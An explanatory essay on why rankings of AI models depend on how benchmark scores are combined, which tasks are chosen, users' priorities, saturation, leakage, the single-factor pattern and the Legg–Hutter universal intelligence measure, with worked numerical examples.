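Even with complete results on agreed tasks, the ranking can depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose model A scores 90 on one benchmark and 30 on another, and model B scores 60 and 55.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60.0 | 57.5 | A |
| Geometric mean | 52.0 | 57.4 | B |
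| Lower of the two scores | 30 | 55 | B |
| Arithmetic mean, after dividing the other benchmark's scores by a human score of 60 | 70.0 | 75.8 | B |
| Mean of the log-odds | 0.68 | 0.30 | A |

Suppose model A scores 90 and 30 on two benchmarks, and model B scores 60 and 55. The arithmetic mean ranks A higher because a point counts the same on either benchmark, and A's 30-point lead on the first is larger than B's 25-point lead on the second. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores' product, ranks B higher because it depends on ratios. B's 55 is nearly twice A's 30, while A's 90 is only one and a half times B's 60. Someone who needs a model for both jobs and can't tolerate failure at either would compare each model's lower score, which also favors B.

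The fourth row uses the same results and the same type of mean as the top row, but with one benchmark's scores expressed as a percentage of the human score, a common and reasonable step. This raises those scores by two thirds and so widens B's lead on that benchmark. The geometric mean doesn't have this problem, because multiplying one benchmark's scores by a constant changes both models' means by the same factor.

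The log-odds row is close to what item response theory does when the benchmarks have equal slopes. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 100%, so A gets a lot of credit for its 90. But an item response fit also gives more weight to benchmarks with steeper slopes. Suppose the two benchmarks are equally difficult. If both have slopes of 0.1, a simple fit puts A ahead by nearly 4 points. If the benchmark on which A scored 90 has a slope of 0.05 and the other has a slope of 0.2, B leads by about 3. Epoch estimates the slopes from the data instead of setting the weights by hand. This keeps an evaluator's preferences out of the weights, but they then reflect how sharply a benchmark separates models, which has no particular connection with how much anyone cares about the task.

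### The choice of tasks

Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* that the choice of tasks often determines which method ranks first. They recalculated rankings on subsets of tasks from collections such as SuperGLUE and VTAB, and the top method changed with the subset. A method's reputation can therefore depend partly on which tasks were popular when it appeared.

The same thing happened with the strongest models of 2026. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and scored a record 170 on the mathematics benchmarks. Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks. An index with more software and less mathematics would have put Fable 5.1 first.

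One such index may already exist. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, publishes an Intelligence Index built from a different set of tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on it in September, 5 points below Fable 5.1, according to the firm's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Epoch's 99% probability in favour of Astra depends on Epoch's choice of benchmarks and on the assumption of a single capability. It accounts for uncertainty from noisy and missing results, but not for uncertainty about which tasks belong in the index.

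The two indexes agree on the current leader. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. But it puts Opus 5.5 about 2 points above GPT-6 Astra, whereas Epoch thinks GPT-6 Astra is probably the better model. GPT-6 Astra's score had fallen from 61 to about 57 in two and a half months, presumably because the tests in the index had changed.

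Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no collection of tasks is large enough to measure a model's overall quality. Their title refers to a children's book in which the *Sesame Street* character Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything and finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. They argue that any benchmark is a particular dataset that particular people put together for particular reasons. Good results on it support claims about that kind of data, not about general ability, even if the benchmark has "general" in its name.

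Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but practical constraints also limit its selection. It leaves out WebDev Arena, where people vote on which of two models built the better website, because Epoch's formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field.

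Epoch has also tested models on work that no benchmark covers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own staff. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index could still be right about which model is best, but an employer can't tell from a score of 174 whether that model is good enough.

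### What different users want

In *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020), Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky treat a leaderboard as a customer who cares only about accuracy. This customer would choose a model that is one point better even if it cost ten times as much to run. Real users also care about cost, speed and reliability, and different users weigh these differently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore recommended that leaderboards also report practical properties, such as a model's size and energy use.

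In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, matching GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 5 points higher. A firm that sorts millions of customer messages may well prefer Sol, while a laboratory working on one hard problem may prefer GPT-6.2 Astra. Publishing the cost beside the score helps both, whereas combining cost and score into one number would require an exchange rate between points and dollars that suits neither.

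### Saturation and leakage

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks typically saturate within one to three years. Models passed the human score on GLUE little more than a year after its release, and on its successor, SuperGLUE, in less than two years.

A plain average gives weight to tasks that every strong model has mastered, even though those tasks no longer separate the models. Item response theory reduces this problem because such tasks have little effect on how it ranks strong models. By Epoch's formula, a model at 169 should score 99.3% on ARC-AGI and a model at 174 should score 99.8%, so the benchmark provides almost no information about which is stronger. WeirdML has a gentler slope and separates them better, with expected scores of 87% and 91%. The ranking of the best models therefore depends on the few of the index's 41 benchmarks that are still hard for them.

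Leaked test questions are harder to correct for. Suppose a developer trains a model on material resembling one benchmark, and this raises its score there from 50% to 73%. With a slope of 0.1, the model looks 10 points more capable on that benchmark. If the model has results on only four equally weighted benchmarks, its index rises by 2.5 points, more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 in September, but with 40 benchmarks the rise is only a quarter of a point. Using many benchmarks therefore limits the effect of an isolated leak, but if a developer optimises for benchmarks in general, all the scores rise together and the fit counts the rise as capability.

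Epoch AI acknowledges this and notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so the gap between open and proprietary models may be larger than it appears in the index. Developers can also choose which results to publish, and the fit cannot correct for bad scores that they withhold. Epoch therefore runs some benchmarks itself and collects others from independent leaderboards that publish their results regardless. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that in October Epoch also announced an initiative to audit benchmarks.

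### One factor behind the scores

Defenders of a single index can reply that the choice of tasks matters little if models that do well on one task also do well on the others. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) found such a pattern in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They looked for a few underlying quantities that could approximate all the scores of about 100 publicly available models on standard benchmarks. One quantity accounted for about 80% of the variation, and three for about 97%. When a single factor is that strong, almost any reasonable weighting of the tasks gives nearly the same ranking.

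How much of the variation in task results one factor explains depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, and each model's result on a task differs from its general ability by an amount with a standard deviation of 4 points. General ability then explains 100/(100 + 16), or 86%, of the variation. Among the strongest models, whose general ability might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, it explains 4/(4 + 16), or 20%. It is obvious without an index that Claude Fable 5.2 is better than LLaMA-7B. People argue about models of similar strength, where a single factor explains the least.

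The remaining differences are not independent from task to task, so a long list of tasks won't necessarily average them out. Astra is ahead on mathematics benchmarks as a group and Fable 5.1 on software benchmarks as a group, so adding ten more mathematics benchmarks would add to Astra's advantage instead of cancelling it. Epoch's own 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a second dimension besides the general one, which separated Anthropic's models because they were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

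The single factor also reflects which models companies have chosen to build. Most large developers train on similar text, and those with more computing power can improve at everything at once. The resulting correlation between task scores may not hold for a model trained for one purpose. It also doesn't hold for people, who find some visual puzzles easy that strong models have found hard. A scale that fits models well can't give such a puzzle a single difficulty that is right for both models and people.

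### All computable tasks

The objections so far concern finite collections, and one might hope to escape them by including every task. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They model a task as an environment, a program that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is its expected total reward $V$ in each environment $\mu$, weighted and added up over the set $E$ of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1:

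$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The weight depends on $K(\mu)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Simple tasks therefore dominate the score, but every task contributes to it, and no one has to choose which to include. No one can calculate the measure, because no general method finds the shortest program for an environment, so Legg and Hutter offered it as a definition that practical tests could approximate.

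A program's length, however, depends on its language or, in the theory's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent P earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent Q earns 0.5 and 0.9. On one machine, the shortest programs for the two environments are 3 and 6 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. P scores 0.114 and Q scores 0.077. Another machine has a built-in instruction that makes the second environment's program the shorter one. If this swaps the weights, P scores 0.027 and Q scores 0.120.

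The choice of reference machine matters little when measuring the complexity of a single long object, because changing the machine changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits. In the intelligence measure, however, those bits can change a task's weight by an enormous factor. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that the reference machine can be chosen so that a simple agent comes arbitrarily close to the highest possible intelligence, or so that AIXI, the theoretical agent Hutter had designed to be optimal, comes arbitrarily close to the lowest. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. Choosing a "natural" machine would restore a definite ranking, but there is no agreed criterion for what makes a machine natural, and the choice affects the ranking just as the choice of tasks does in a benchmark.

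They also proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does. One model can outperform another on every task only within a limited set of tasks. When that happens, any rule whose total rises with each task score ranks that model first, whatever the weights. Model A scores 90 and 30 while model B scores 60 and 55, so neither is better on both tasks, and their ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted.
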